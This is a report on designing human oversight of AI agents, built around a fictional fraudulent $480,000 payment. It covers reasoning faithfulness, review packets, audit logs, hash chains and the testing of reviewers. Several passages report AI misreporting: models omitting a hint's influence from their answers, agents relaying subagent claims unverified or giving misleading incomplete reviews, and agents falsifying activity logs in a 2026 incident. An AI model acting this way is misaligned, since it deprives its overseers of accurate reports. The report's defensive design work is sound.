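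A keyword search found acknowledgements of hints in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. Young interprets this as models recognising a hint's influence and leaving it out of what they tell the user. But a long chain of thought has more chances to contain a matching word than a short answer, so the real gap may be smaller. Three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, so the scoring method also matters. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that reasoning models are more faithful than other models but far from perfect.

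It can also be hard to tell which parts of the reasoning mattered. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, studied small models solving mathematics problems. They stopped the reasoning after each step and had the model finish from there 50 times, counting how often it reached its original answer. They counted a step as important if adding it changed that proportion substantially. In one solution, two similar-looking steps each raised the possibility of an error, but one made no difference while the other increased the chance of reaching the original answer from about 52% to 94%. AI judges that read the text identified the important steps better than a simple baseline, but fell well short of what was achievable.

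The models tested had up to eight billion parameters and worked on mathematics, so the result may not hold for the larger models behind commercial agents. Still, a payments reviewer who skims an agent's reasoning for the decisive step could easily pick the wrong one.

The agent's reasoning is still useful because it can point the reviewer to possible problems. Young cites an argument by Baker and colleagues that reasoning can help people monitor a model even when it does not fully reflect the model's computation. If the payment agent writes "no time to confirm the new account", the reviewer should stop the payment, but the absence of such a remark is only weak evidence that the payment is safe.

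Even perfectly faithful reasoning from the agent would not have exposed Wednesday's theft. It would have shown that the agent prepared the payment to the account ending 9026 because that account was in the supplier record. The reviewer needed evidence about the account from outside the agent's work.

### What overseers needed in a biology laboratory

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) observed a computational biology laboratory that tests how well AI agents do ordinary research tasks. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The laboratory normally calculates an average for each fly and then averages across the flies, but the agent used a single fly to represent the group. By chance, that fly was close to the average, so the results fell within the permitted range. After tracing how the agent had produced them, the lead researcher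 called the work "numerically right but methodologically wrong."

A payment agent that never compared invoices with contracts would look as reliable as one that did, as long as suppliers sent correct invoices. A reviewer who sees only the amount and the payee cannot tell the two agents apart.

In another task, the agent had to work out from video when each of a fly's legs was on the ground. The lead researcher checked this kind of analysis with a graph of the left and right front legs. These legs alternate when a fly walks, so if the two lines do not move in opposite directions, an earlier step has gone wrong. The researcher can see this at a glance, without reading a log.

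The graph cannot show every error. The laboratory uses one programming language that counts from zero and another that counts from one. If an agent moves data between them without adjusting, every label will be off by one video frame. The lines will still alternate and the graph will still look plausible, so even an expert with a well-chosen graph needs a separate check for this error.

Passi and Singh conclude that effective oversight requires adequate knowledge of the system, sufficient observation of what it does, meaningful control over it and timely intervention when it fails. They found that builders concentrate on intervention and neglect knowledge and observation, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to add than a usable account of the agent's work. The company's original approval screen had the same weakness, since reviewers could click "reject" but saw no evidence that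 would give them a reason to.

The fieldwork covers one laboratory, where the researchers examined finished test runs and could repeat them, whereas a payments reviewer works to a deadline and cannot rerun a bank transfer. The fieldwork is still a useful addition because it observes experts checking realistic work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticises research on oversight for relying mostly on artificial verification tasks or high-level argument.

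### Can a reviewer have too much context?

One objection is that reviewers who already have too many payments to check will be overwhelmed by information about each one. Passi and Singh describe a test in which five cooperating agents had to name the two US presidents' birth cities that are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words. At 240 words a minute, reading them would take half an hour, two and a half times as long as a payment review. Mitchell and colleagues add that the relevant details are scattered across components that can change or disappear, and that a simple question, such as why an agent chose a particular tool, may be impossible to answer in practice.

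This is a good reason not to show reviewers everything. They need much less than that for sufficient context. Passi and Singh themselves recommend "actionable, not exhaustive, transparency", which means showing the cues that let someone recognise a failure while they can still act. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers also decided slightly faster when they saw the relevant steps linked to the action than when they saw a full log.

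Selection is also risky because the designer has to decide in advance which cues matter. A new kind of fraud might show up only in the details the designer left out. The company could let reviewers open the complete record from any line of the packet. It could also have reviewers do some of the seven daily random reviews using the original records instead of the packet. If they found an error that the packet would not have revealed, the company would know what to add to it.

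The right amount of detail also depends on the reviewer. Passi and Singh suggest that an expert on a high-stakes task may need detailed records of the agent's actions, while a novice may need alerts and simpler summaries. A novice who needs the simpler summaries probably should not decide on a $480,000 payment alone.

### Making reviewers think before they agree

A reviewer with a good packet may still glance at the agent's recommendation and accept it. Because of anchoring, people are more likely to agree with a recommendation they see before forming their own view. One remedy is to hide the agent's recommendation until the reviewer has recorded a provisional decision.

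This suits the loan officer, who could read the application and note a decision before seeing the agent's score, then explain any difference. If each application took five minutes, the officer could handle 12 an hour instead of 360. The payments company can hide less from a reviewer, who must see a payment to judge it, but its software could withhold the agent's summary until the reviewer had examined the sources.

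Judging first is an example of cognitive forcing, which means designing a task so that people must think before they can continue. Medicine uses similar methods, such as making a doctor consider an alternative before accepting a diagnosis. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance on AI suggestions compared with simply showing explanations, but participants tended to find the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome.

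A newer experiment found less clear benefits. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with an AI-generated plan and draft. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step. One group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, another considered how the result would change if a key step were different, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

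The people who identified assumptions accepted the fewest faulty plans, significantly fewer than those who considered a changed step. In direct comparisons, however, none of the three exercises significantly reduced over-reliance relative to the group that did no exercise. Ghosh and colleagues still favour the assumptions exercise and report that it did not increase mental workload. Participants thought the changed-step exercise was more helpful, although it had the highest rate of over-reliance. A company that chose its approval screen based on reviewers' preferences might therefore choose a less effective one.

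A question about assumptions would suit the $480,000 payment, which depended on the assumption that Monday's email came from the supplier. But if answering it added one minute to every 12-minute review, the two reviewers could handle 55 payments a day instead of 60. The company has already committed 53 of those reviews, so its random reviews would fall from seven to two. Reviewers may also start to click through a question that appears every time. It would make more sense to ask it only for the first payment to a new account and for the very largest payments.

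### Should a second AI system prepare or check the packet?

A second AI system could read thousands of words of logs in seconds without tiring. It might compare Monday's email with the supplier's earlier correspondence and point out a change in style. In Anthropic's experiment, an automated classifier blocked far more of the dangerous commands than human testers did, which gives some reason to think a second system could help.

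Sceptics worry that using AI to check an agent's work would repeat the agent's mistakes or add new ones. Some of Dissanayake and colleagues' participants asked the coding agent to check its own work or write the tests, which looked like verification but did not necessarily include an independent judgement about what might be wrong. Smyth and colleagues found that requiring agents to delegate to other agents increased the share of files covered, but most of the reviews that remained incomplete were still misleading. They also quote Anthropic's warning that Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". The AI judges in Du and colleagues' study often could not tell which steps had mattered.

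A second system that sees only the agent's summary can assess little more than whether the summary is plausible. Smyth and colleagues used an AI judge themselves, but ordinary code first worked out from the log which files each agent had covered. The judge received that list along with the agent's report, so it could compare the claims with independent facts. Anthropic's classifier reads the record with the agent's explanations removed.

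The payments company could therefore have ordinary software fill in the packet's facts from bank statements, the mail server and change logs. An AI checker could add a warning or a question, but not remove a line or mark a payment as safe. A false warning would cost one $18 review, while a false reassurance could cost $480,000.

Warnings still take reviewers' time. If the checker flagged 5% of the day's 600 payments, it would send the reviewers 30, half of what they can handle. Reviewers might also start to treat the absence of a warning as approval. To discourage this, the packet should list what the checker examined and what it could not confirm, for example: "The checker compared the email with earlier correspondence. It could not confirm who owns the account."

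## The audit record: what to keep and how to show it is complete

An audit record consists of a copy of the review packet and evidence of what the agent did before the review and what happened afterwards. The company needs to keep all of this for an auditor who arrives six months later to be able to use the packet. The auditor will want to know whether the record covers the right things, whether anyone has altered it and whether any entries are missing, which is the hardest to rule out.

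### Activity, provenance and decisions

An activity log lists events in time order: the agent read an email, edited a record and prepared the $480,000 payment. A provenance record traces where each fact came from, so somebody can follow the account number on the payment back to the email that supplied it. A decision record states who decided, under what mandate, on what information and why.

| Question | Activity log | Provenance record | Decision record |
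|---|---|---|---|
| When did the supplier's account change? | Monday, 10:15 | Monday, 10:15 | No answer |
| Where did the new account number come from? | No direct answer, though the email is among the entries | An email from an outside sender | Only if the reviewer looked and said so |
| Who released the money, and were they entitled to? | A login name | No answer | The reviewer, with the limit of their mandate |
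| Why did they release it? | No answer | No answer | The payee matched the supplier record |

Agent software usually produces the activity log without much extra work. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) distinguishes activity journals from decision journals and prints a sample log from an agent that drafts emails for approval. The log contains the rule that triggered the approval request and the person's reply, which asked the agent to change an event's date, but not what the person saw or why they wanted the change. In the same sample, a language model read the earlier entries to decide whether approval was due, so a missing entry could also make the software skip a checkpoint.

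For recording provenance, Surapani and colleagues recommend PROV, a vocabulary from the World Wide Web Consortium. It links each piece of data to its source, each activity to the agent that carried it out, and each agent to whoever it acted for. The account number in Wednesday's payment came from the supplier record, which was edited on Monday based on the email. An investigator can follow those links in seconds, but might need hours to find the same path in a long log. The drawback is that the records can get large, because an agent may consult thousands of documents. Surapani and colleagues mention the option of keeping full provenance for high-risk actions and summaries for the rest.

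In a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and the software company Strata, cited by Surapani and colleagues, only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor in all their environments. JPMorganChase's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, the bank's July 2026 response to a consultation by the international Financial Stability Board, recommends keeping enough records to reconstruct "who authorized material actions, under which scope, and how authority evolved".

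### What to record for one decision

The schema below covers one reviewed payment. The right-hand column shows what the company would have recorded if it had used the schema with its original approval screen. The versions, times and limits are fictional.

| Field | What to keep | The $480,000 payment |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | One number shared by every system that handles the action | Payment 20417 |
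| Versions | The model, prompt, tools, permissions and approval rules in force | Model 3.2, prompt 41, rule "review every payment" |
| Instructions | The agent's standing instructions and its task, word for word | "Prepare payment of all invoices due today" |
| Tool calls and results | Each request the agent made and the response | Monday 10:15: replace 4471 with 9026, accepted. Wednesday 13:40: prepare payment, accepted |
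| Documents | A copy of each source as the agent found it | Monday's email with the sender's address, the invoice, the supplier record as it stood on Wednesday |
| Packet | The screen as the reviewer saw it, and what they opened | Amount, payee, "payee matches record". The reviewer opened nothing else |
| Reviewer and mandate | Who decided, how they signed in and what they may decide | Reviewer 2, signed in with a security key, may release up to $500,000 |
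| Times | When the request arrived, and when the reviewer opened and decided it | 13:40:00, 14:02:05, 14:03:17 |
| Decision | The option chosen and what choosing it means | Approved: "I have compared the payee with the supplier record" |
| Reasons | The facts that settled it, in the reviewer's words | "Payee matches, invoice due today" |
| Dissent | Objections, warnings and refusals that somebody overruled | None |
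| Result | What happened, from the system that did it | Bank confirms transfer to 9026 at 14:03:20 |
| Corrections | Later additions under their own date, with the original intact | Friday 09:30: supplier reports that 9026 is not its account |

This record helps the reviewer because it preserves a screen that showed no sign of Monday's change. It reflects less well on the company, which designed that screen and allowed 72 seconds for the review.

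Software can fill in every field except the reasons and any objections, so the reviewer has to write only those. The documents have to be copies because the company has since corrected the supplier record, and a link would open the corrected version. The agent's own explanations are also worth keeping, labeled as the agent's account.

Clocks need some care when several systems supply the times, because an error in one clock can put events in the wrong order. The fraudulent email arrived at 10:12 and the agent changed the account at 10:15. If the mail server's clock ran five minutes fast, the record would put the email at 10:17, after the change it caused.

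The field for dissent matters most when someone has been overruled. If a clerk held the payment and a manager released it, a file with only the final approval would make the decision look unanimous. Corrections go in as new entries, never as edits. SAFR's audit log, which Rajah & Tann Asia describe as append-only, works the same way. The company should also keep a record of the escalation route that applied on the day. IAPP lists this as evidence of human oversight, together with the named reviewer, their authority and the trigger for intervening.

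### Why running the agent again is no substitute

The company would not need to store all this if it could reproduce the agent's behavior by giving it the same task again. Financial regulation allows something similar for simpler software. Rule 17a-4 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which governs securities brokers' records, lets a broker regenerate its reports on unusual account activity when a regulator asks, instead of storing them. If the broker's system has changed too much to reproduce a report, the broker must supply the parameters it used, according to *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers* in the eCFR, a continuously updated online version of US federal regulations.

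Such a report is a fixed calculation on stored data. An agent's run, by contrast, is partly random, as *NovaFabric* (2026), a design for preserving evidence of agents' runs, points out. The same email could lead the agent to change the account in one run and ask a question in the next. The model's supplier may also have updated or withdrawn the model since the original run, and the inbox and the supplier record will have changed. A rerun that ended in the same payment would show only that the agent could have behaved that way on Wednesday. The reviewer's decision can't be repeated under the original conditions either, because the reviewer now knows about the theft.

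Reruns are still useful for finding causes. In a test environment, the company could give the agent Monday's email 100 times and count how often it changes the account. This would require the original email, prompt and model version, which is another reason to keep them.

### Hash chains

The company has to be able to show that nobody has changed the record. The usual method uses a hash function, which turns text of any length into a short code. The payment gateway described earlier uses such a code as a payment's fingerprint. Changing one character changes the code, and finding another text with the same code is not feasible.

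In a hash chain, each entry's code depends on the entry's text and on the code before it:

**h_i = H(h_(i-1) || r_i)**

Here r_i is the text of entry i, h_i is its hash, H is the hash function, and || means joining the two pieces before hashing them. The chain starts from a fixed value, h_0. *NovaFabric* traces the idea to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping documents.

Three entries about the stolen $480,000 might look like this. Real hashes are much longer, and these are made up.

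| Entry | Text | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Monday 10:15: agent replaces 4471 with 9026 | Starting value and text 1 | a41f |
| 2 | Wednesday 14:03: reviewer approves $480,000 to 9026 | a41f and text 2 | 7c09 |
| 3 | Wednesday 14:03: gateway sends $480,000 to 9026 | 7c09 and text 3 | e25b |

Suppose a manager later adds "after telephone confirmation" to the first entry. The new text produces a different hash, say 58d3, which doesn't match the stored a41f. If the manager also replaces a41f with 58d3, the second entry's hash no longer matches, because 7c09 was computed from a41f. Deleting the second entry breaks the chain too, because the third entry would then follow a41f, but its hash was computed from 7c09.

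*aiAuthZ* (2026), a design that checks agents' permissions on a separate machine, also puts a sequence number into each hash. Its verification tool recalculates the chain from the start and reports the first break. It identifies the break as a missing number, a wrong predecessor or altered content, so an investigator knows what kind of tampering or fault to look for.

An insider who controls the whole log can edit the first entry and recalculate every hash after it, and the chain will still pass verification. They can also delete the latest entries, because what remains is still a valid chain. *aiAuthZ* acknowledges that only a hash stored somewhere else will expose a complete rewrite.

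### Outside copies, timestamps and Merkle trees

The company only has to send out the latest hash, e25b, because it depends on every earlier entry. The company's external auditor could store the hash without seeing any payment. If the company sends the latest hash every hour, an insider has at most an hour to rewrite a new entry unnoticed. Whoever holds the hashes has to be independent of the company. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), another proposal for preserving evidence about agents, notes that when an organisation runs its own log, outsiders still have to trust it.

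A trusted timestamp uses an outside service to prove that a text existed by a certain time. The company sends a hash of the text to the timestamping service, which adds the time and signs the result in a format set by the internet standard RFC 3161. If the company had timestamped the reviewer's reasons on Wednesday afternoon, nobody could claim that the reviewer wrote them on Friday, after the theft came to light, though the timestamp wouldn't prove that the reasons were true.

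To check a single entry in a plain chain, an outsider has to work through everything that follows it. A Merkle tree avoids this by combining hashes in pairs. With four entries, the software hashes each entry, then hashes the first two results together and the last two together, and then combines those two hashes into one, the root. To prove that the third entry belongs to the log, the company hands over that entry, the hash of the fourth and the combined hash of the first two. The outsider recalculates the root from these and compares it with the published one.

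The number of hashes needed grows slowly with the size of the log. Twelve would be enough to verify one of a week's 3,000 payments, so a supplier's lawyer could check the entry for a disputed payment without seeing anyone else's. *Right to History* (2026) cites work by Crosby and Wallach in which a log of 80 million events required only 3 KB of proof. A similar calculation, called a consistency proof, shows that today's log contains all of yesterday's entries unchanged. Certificate Transparency, the public log of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, works this way at very large scale. For 600 payments a day, a hash chain with hourly outside copies is probably enough, unless outsiders often ask to check individual entries.

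### An unaltered log can still be incomplete

These methods protect entries once they are in the log, but they can't reveal an event that was never logged. If Monday's change had bypassed the logging software, the log would hold two entries instead of three, and its hash chain would still verify.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) gives a proof that signed entries and an outside copy of their hash cannot reveal whether a forbidden action was omitted. The omission changes neither, so both still verify whether or not the action took place. Developers of such systems sometimes acknowledge this limit. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a tamper-evident recorder, lists completeness as an "explicit non-goal". It guarantees the integrity of the events that reach it, but not that every event will reach it.

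*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* also reports a test from a recent preprint, in which researchers introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into agents' logs. A hash-chained log kept by the harness itself revealed none of them, while a log kept outside the harness revealed all 28. A harness that leaves out an event still chains the entries it does write, so the chain stays intact. This explanation should hold elsewhere, although the test was small and the faults were artificial.

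Agents falsified activity logs in a 2026 incident, so an agent must not write its own audit record. At the payments company, the approval service, payment gateway, mail server and supplier database can write it instead, as long as the agent cannot edit what they store.

Incomplete logs also make it much easier to show that something happened than that it didn't. A single authentic entry proves that the agent changed one supplier's bank details without a review. After a theft, the finance director will first ask whether it changed any others. To show that it didn't, the company needs independent records in which any other change would have appeared.

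### How to test for missing entries

The company can begin by giving each tool a single access route that writes to the log. The payment gateway already holds the only bank credentials. It should write its log entry before it sends the money, and hold the payment if the log is unavailable. Changes to supplier records also need a single logged route. To check that there is only one, someone has to list every credential that can edit the database, including any spare password a developer kept for emergencies.

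Sequence numbers reveal requests lost on the way to the log if the gateway assigns them before passing the requests on. If request 419 is lost, the log will jump from 418 to 420 and somebody can ask about the missing one. If the log instead numbers entries as they arrive, a lost request leaves no gap. US futures exchanges must keep "unalterable, sequentially identified records" of customers' orders, including those that were cancelled or never filled, according to the rule as reproduced by the legal reference site FindLaw. The payments company should likewise number the requests that reviewers refused or left to expire.

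Neither measure detects a payment that bypassed the gateway. To find one, the company has to compare its log with a record kept by someone else, such as the bank statement, which software could do each evening. If the statement lists 603 payments and the log 600, at least three payments are missing from the log. Comparing totals is not enough, because one missing entry and one invented entry cancel out, so the software should match each payment by its reference number. A log entry with no match at the bank may be for a payment that failed or is still in transit, or it may be fabricated.

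The company could detect a missing entry for Monday's change by comparing the supplier database with the previous night's copy. On an average day eight accounts will differ, and the log should have an entry for each. The bank statement could not reveal the missing entry, because no money moved that day.

Some events leave no trace in other systems. If the agent read a document and did nothing with it, the log may hold the only record. A telephone bill can confirm that a reviewer called the supplier at 14:20 for three minutes, but not what anyone said. Reconciliation also proves little if the same administrator can edit both logs. A company should therefore not claim without qualification that its record is complete. It can defend a narrower statement, for example that the log includes every payment on the bank's statements and every change to the supplier database between two dates.

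### What the law requires

Logging laws apply to particular systems and industries, and the ones described here probably don't cover the payments company. The bank whose agent assesses loan applications would have duties under the EU's AI Act from December 2027.

The EU AI Act's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The article specifies minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, where the log must record the period of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. On a literal reading, it therefore doesn't require a lending agent's log to name the loan officer who reviewed a decision.

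*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that this reading misses the purpose of the article. Many failures in work shared between people and AI come from confusion over roles or from poor oversight, which a log of inputs, outputs and errors doesn't capture. The paper proposes that logs also record when authority passes between system and person, the system's intended and actual roles, and who owned the final decision. This is one proposed interpretation, and technical standards may settle the matter. Nannini and colleagues list two draft standards that deal with logging, which the European standards bodies hoped to finish by the end of 2026.

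Article 19 requires providers to retain the logs, and Surapani and colleagues add that providers must make them available to authorities. Under Article 26(6), in the European Commission's text, deployers must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Banks keep them as part of the documentation that financial law already requires. Six months is short for a disputed decision, because a rejected applicant may take longer than that to find a lawyer. A deployer would do better to base the retention period on how long people have to bring a claim.

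The SEC's Rule 17a-4 is more demanding. Brokers must keep some records for six years and many others for three, with the first two years in an easily accessible place. These records include business communications and any approvals of them, documents that grant someone discretion over an account, and every revision of the firm's procedures manual. These three groups correspond closely to a reviewer's decisions, mandate and approval rules.

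Before January 2023, brokers who stored these records electronically had to use a format that nobody could rewrite or erase. They can now keep a time-stamped audit trail instead, according to the SEC's *Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2023). The trail must record every change and deletion, with the time and, where applicable, the person responsible, and must allow the firm to re-create the original. The audit-trail requirement applies only to final records that the rules require, according to a summary by the law firm WilmerHale, *SEC Adopts Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2022). It would usually not cover an agent's abandoned drafts.

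The same rule requires systems to check automatically that they store records completely. FINRA (2022), the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, describes the aim as capturing each original record completely and accurately when it enters the system. This protects against a document losing its last page, but it would not detect a payment that nobody recorded.

21 CFR Part 11, the US rules for drug makers and other companies regulated by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), focuses more on the person signing. eCFR's *Controls for closed systems* requires computer-generated audit trails that independently record operators' actions and keep earlier information visible after a change. eCFR's *Signature manifestations* requires a signed electronic record to show the signer's printed name, the date and time, and what the signature means, such as review, approval, responsibility or authorship.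 The Code of Federal Regulations (2012) also requires signatures to be linked to their records so that nobody can detach them.

The payments company could easily improve its records by including what each signature means. On Wednesday, "approved" could have meant that the reviewer compared two fields on a screen, or that they confirmed the account with the supplier. If the button had been labeled with the second meaning, a reviewer who had not called the supplier would have had a reason to stop before pressing it.

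### Privacy and the monitoring of reviewers

A thorough record also gathers sensitive information in one place. For a loan, it might hold the applicant's payslips, bank statements and correspondence. Surapani and colleagues warn that such a log becomes a valuable target for attackers, and suggest encrypting selected fields, restricting access by purpose and managing how long the data is kept. Under European law, the bank needs the payslips to explain a refusal but may not keep personal data longer than necessary.

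Removing data from a hash chain breaks its links, so *aiAuthZ* hashes the decisions and fingerprints of the encrypted contents instead of the contents themselves. When the retention period ends, the software erases the contents and adds an entry recording the deletion. The chain still verifies, and the time and outcome of the decision remain. Short or predictable data can still be guessed from its fingerprint. For example, anyone who has the fingerprint of a salary can try every plausible salary until one matches. To prevent this, the software should mix in random characters before hashing and erase those too.

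Reviewers also have reason to worry, because the schema records when they opened each payment, what they read and how long they took. A manager could use those times to rank staff by speed, which would encourage the hurried approvals that the record is supposed to expose. If managers instead punished quick decisions, reviewers would leave payments open while they did something else.

The record doesn't need everything that software could collect about reviewers. A list of the documents a reviewer opened helps show whether the decision was informed, but webcam images and keystrokes add little. The company could use individual review times only when investigating particular payments, use combined figures for everything else, and tell reviewers both rules in advance. EU employers must inform workers before using a high-risk AI system on them. That rule wouldn't cover an ordinary log, which is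 not an AI system, but it could cover software that uses AI to rate reviewers from the log.

### Lawsuits, cost and formulaic reasons

A company's lawyers may prefer a thinner record because a good one makes a bad decision easier to prove. The other side can obtain the record and quote from it, and a note that nobody confirmed the account "because payment is due today" would hurt the company's case. But without the record, the email, the bank statement and the stolen money would still be in evidence, and the company would lose mainly the proof of whatever care its reviewer had taken. It can reduce the legal risk by keeping speculation and legal advice out of the record and by setting deletion dates before any dispute begins. Deleting records once a claim is likely can look like concealment and may be unlawful.

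Reviewers' time limits the record more than storage does. If each payment's file were 5 MB, a year's payments would take up about 750 GB, which fits on an ordinary disk drive. But spending even a minute writing each reason would use up most of the reviewers' spare capacity.

JPMorganChase argues that traceability should be proportionate to the risk of the deployment. For the company's 555 unreviewed payments, that could mean keeping an activity log, links to the invoices and the number of the rule that allowed each payment. A person also made a decision about those payments by setting the $15,000 threshold, and the company needs to record that decision and its reasons only once.

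Reviewers who must write dozens of reasons a day will probably start to reuse them. "Payee matches, invoice due today" is true of nearly every payment in the queue, so it gives an outsider almost no information about any one of them. Drop-down menus also produce repeated reasons, but they are adequate where a single fact settles the matter, such as a duplicate invoice number. For the first payment to a new account, the reason should include something that would be false of most other payments, such as "Called the number in the contract at 14:20. Finance director read back the account number." The software can supply the amount, the dates and the documents, and leave the reviewer to add the fact that decided the matter. The software should not let the agent draft the reason, because a busy reviewer might then sign a convincing description of checks that nobody made.

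## Testing whether a checkpoint works, and keeps working

A company can give its reviewers authority, context and a good record and still not know whether they catch wrong payments. It can't tell from the approval rate, because perfect reviewers would approve 99.8% of payments, nearly the same as the 100% approved by reviewers who check nothing.

That difference is too small to detect quickly. The payments company's two reviewers examine 53 actions a day, so if one action in 500 is an error, they see an error about every nine working days. Even perfect reviewers would refuse nothing in about 59% of weeks. If one change of bank details in 50 is fraudulent, they still see an error only about every four days.

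Real errors are also a biased test, because the company learns of a miss only when somebody notices it. A supplier is more likely to call about a missing payment than a duplicate one. Unreported misses aren't counted, so the reviewers look better than they are.

### Six measures and how they mislead

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, judges oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. A company can't directly count the harm that oversight prevented, so it has to rely on less direct measures.

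| Measure | Definition | How it can mislead or be gamed |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | The share of wrong actions that reviewers stop | Reviewers can raise it by refusing almost everything |
| False rejection rate | The share of correct actions that reviewers refuse or hold | Reviewers can cut it to zero by approving everything |
| Override rate | The share of all reviewed actions that reviewers reject or change | It falls when the agent improves and when reviewers stop checking. Reviewers can meet a target by changing trivial details |
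| Decision time against reading time | How long the reviewer had the item open, compared with how long the packet takes to read | A reviewer can leave the item open and do something else |
| Decisions changed after a challenge | The share of disputed decisions that a second person reverses | It leaves out people who don't know how to complain or are afraid to |
| Time to stop | The time between the order to stop and the agent's last action | Staff who expect a drill will be ready for it |

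The detection rate and the false rejection rate need to be read together. Suppose the reviewers catch 60% of errors and wrongly hold 2% of correct actions. They would hold about 17 correct actions for every error they caught. At $200 per delay, those 17 holds would cost $3,400, much less than the smallest payment the company sends for review.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI systems that write and test software, compares the override rate with the machine's measured error rate and argues that an operator who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not reviewing. At the payments company, reviewers would have to approve every action for 28 working days, or 1,500 in a row, before the chance of perfect reviewers doing the same fell to about 5%. An override rate that matches the error rate doesn't prove much, because reviewers who refused one payment in 500 at random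 would also match it and would miss nearly every error.

A reviewer who decides in less time than the packet takes to read cannot have read all of it. Otherwise, speed is hard to interpret. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues tested an interface that set out a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether reviewers take longer, and ask for more information, when actions are more complex or the stakes are higher. A reviewer who spends three minutes each on a routine invoice and the first payment to a new account is probably not adjusting to the risk.

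Nearly all the challenges at the payments company will come from suppliers whose payments a reviewer held, because people who receive fraudulent payments have no reason to complain. The measure therefore detects false rejections but few missed errors. For decisions about individuals, *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns against judging an appeals process by the number of appeals. It recommends checking that people can use the process and that a different person re-examines the case.

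The time it takes to stop an agent matters only relative to how fast the harm happens. The bank confirmed the $480,000 transfer three seconds after the approval, so no stop button could have prevented that payment. A stop that takes two minutes could still protect the rest of the day's payments.

### Singapore's advice on auditing reviewers

Section 2.2.2 of IMDA's framework advises organisations to audit regularly whether human oversight is effective. Version 1.5, which IMDA published in May 2026 after feedback from more than 60 companies, added two indicators to monitor. A low override rate may indicate rubber-stamping, and short response times may indicate automation bias or fatigue. IMDA also suggests using data analytics to find reviewers whose decisions differ significantly from the norm.

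These checks take little extra work because the approval software already holds the data, and IMDA describes them only as possible signals. A low override rate may only mean that the agent is reliable. Searching for outliers can also mislead. If nine reviewers approve everything and a tenth refuses one payment a week, the analysis will flag the tenth, who may be the only one phoning suppliers to check.

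The indicators are therefore better for deciding which reviews to examine than for judging the reviewers. IMDA combines them with training in common agent failures, such as relying on outdated policies, and asks organisations to make sure reviewers know the subject they are reviewing. To find out how many errors reviewers catch, a company needs cases where it already knows the answer.

### Seeded test cases

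A seeded test case is a known faulty item placed among real ones to measure whether reviewers catch it. Airports have used such cases for years to test baggage screeners. Screeners almost never see a real bomb, so threat image projection adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's bag. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) explains that this exposes screeners to threats more often, gives them regular feedback and measures the share they catch. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who fall below a minimum score to retrain and pass a test before they resume screening.

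The method depends on realistic images. At the airport in the study, screeners caught 88% of the projected threats. But 51 screeners who rated a sample of 600 images judged about 34% unrealistic, because the object was oddly placed or no terrorist would have put it there. One example was a gun lying on top of a small purse. Unrealistic threats should generally be easier to spot, so the 88% probably overstates how many real ones the screeners would catch. The scores are still useful for comparing screeners, since those who do well on projected threats also tend to do well on a certification test.

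Screeners criticized 65% of the images that showed a threat among loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those that showed one inside a bag. The payments company should likewise put its faults inside complete packets, with a plausible sender, a normal amount and a full invoice history. The faults also should not trigger error messages, which would make them too easy to catch. Dissanayake and colleagues found that people readily identified faulty code when a check visibly failed.

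Managers may see low scores. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes similar trials of scientific peer review. In one, 203 reviewers found about a third of ten major errors. In another, 522 reviewers found an average of 2.6 out of nine, and short training packages improved scores only modestly.

### What 60 seeded cases can prove

If reviewers miss a share *m* of errors, the chance that they catch *n* seeded cases in a row is (1 − *m*)^*n*. Suppose the payments company seeds 60 cases and the reviewers catch them all. If their true miss rate were 5%, they would still have had a 4.6% chance of catching all 60. The company can therefore be 95% confident only that the miss rate is below about 5%.

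| Seeded cases, none missed | Highest miss rate still plausible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 15 | 18% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

Seeding one case a day would use one of the seven reviews that the company had set aside for random checks, and would produce 60 cases in 12 weeks at a cost of $1,080. Waiting for 60 real errors would take more than two years, since one occurs about every nine days. But each reviewer would see only 30 of the 60 seeded cases, so a reviewer who caught all 30 could still have a miss rate of 10%. If the cases covered four kinds of error equally, there would be 15 of each kind, and reviewers who caught all 15 seeded stolen accounts could still be missing 18% of real ones.

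Reviewers will probably miss some of the seeded cases. Their results can test the assumption, used earlier to calculate which payments to review, that a careful review catches 60% of errors. If reviewers caught 36 out of 60, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 47% to 72%. The threshold at which a review pays for itself would then be between about $12,500 and $19,000, so $15,000 would still be a reasonable choice.

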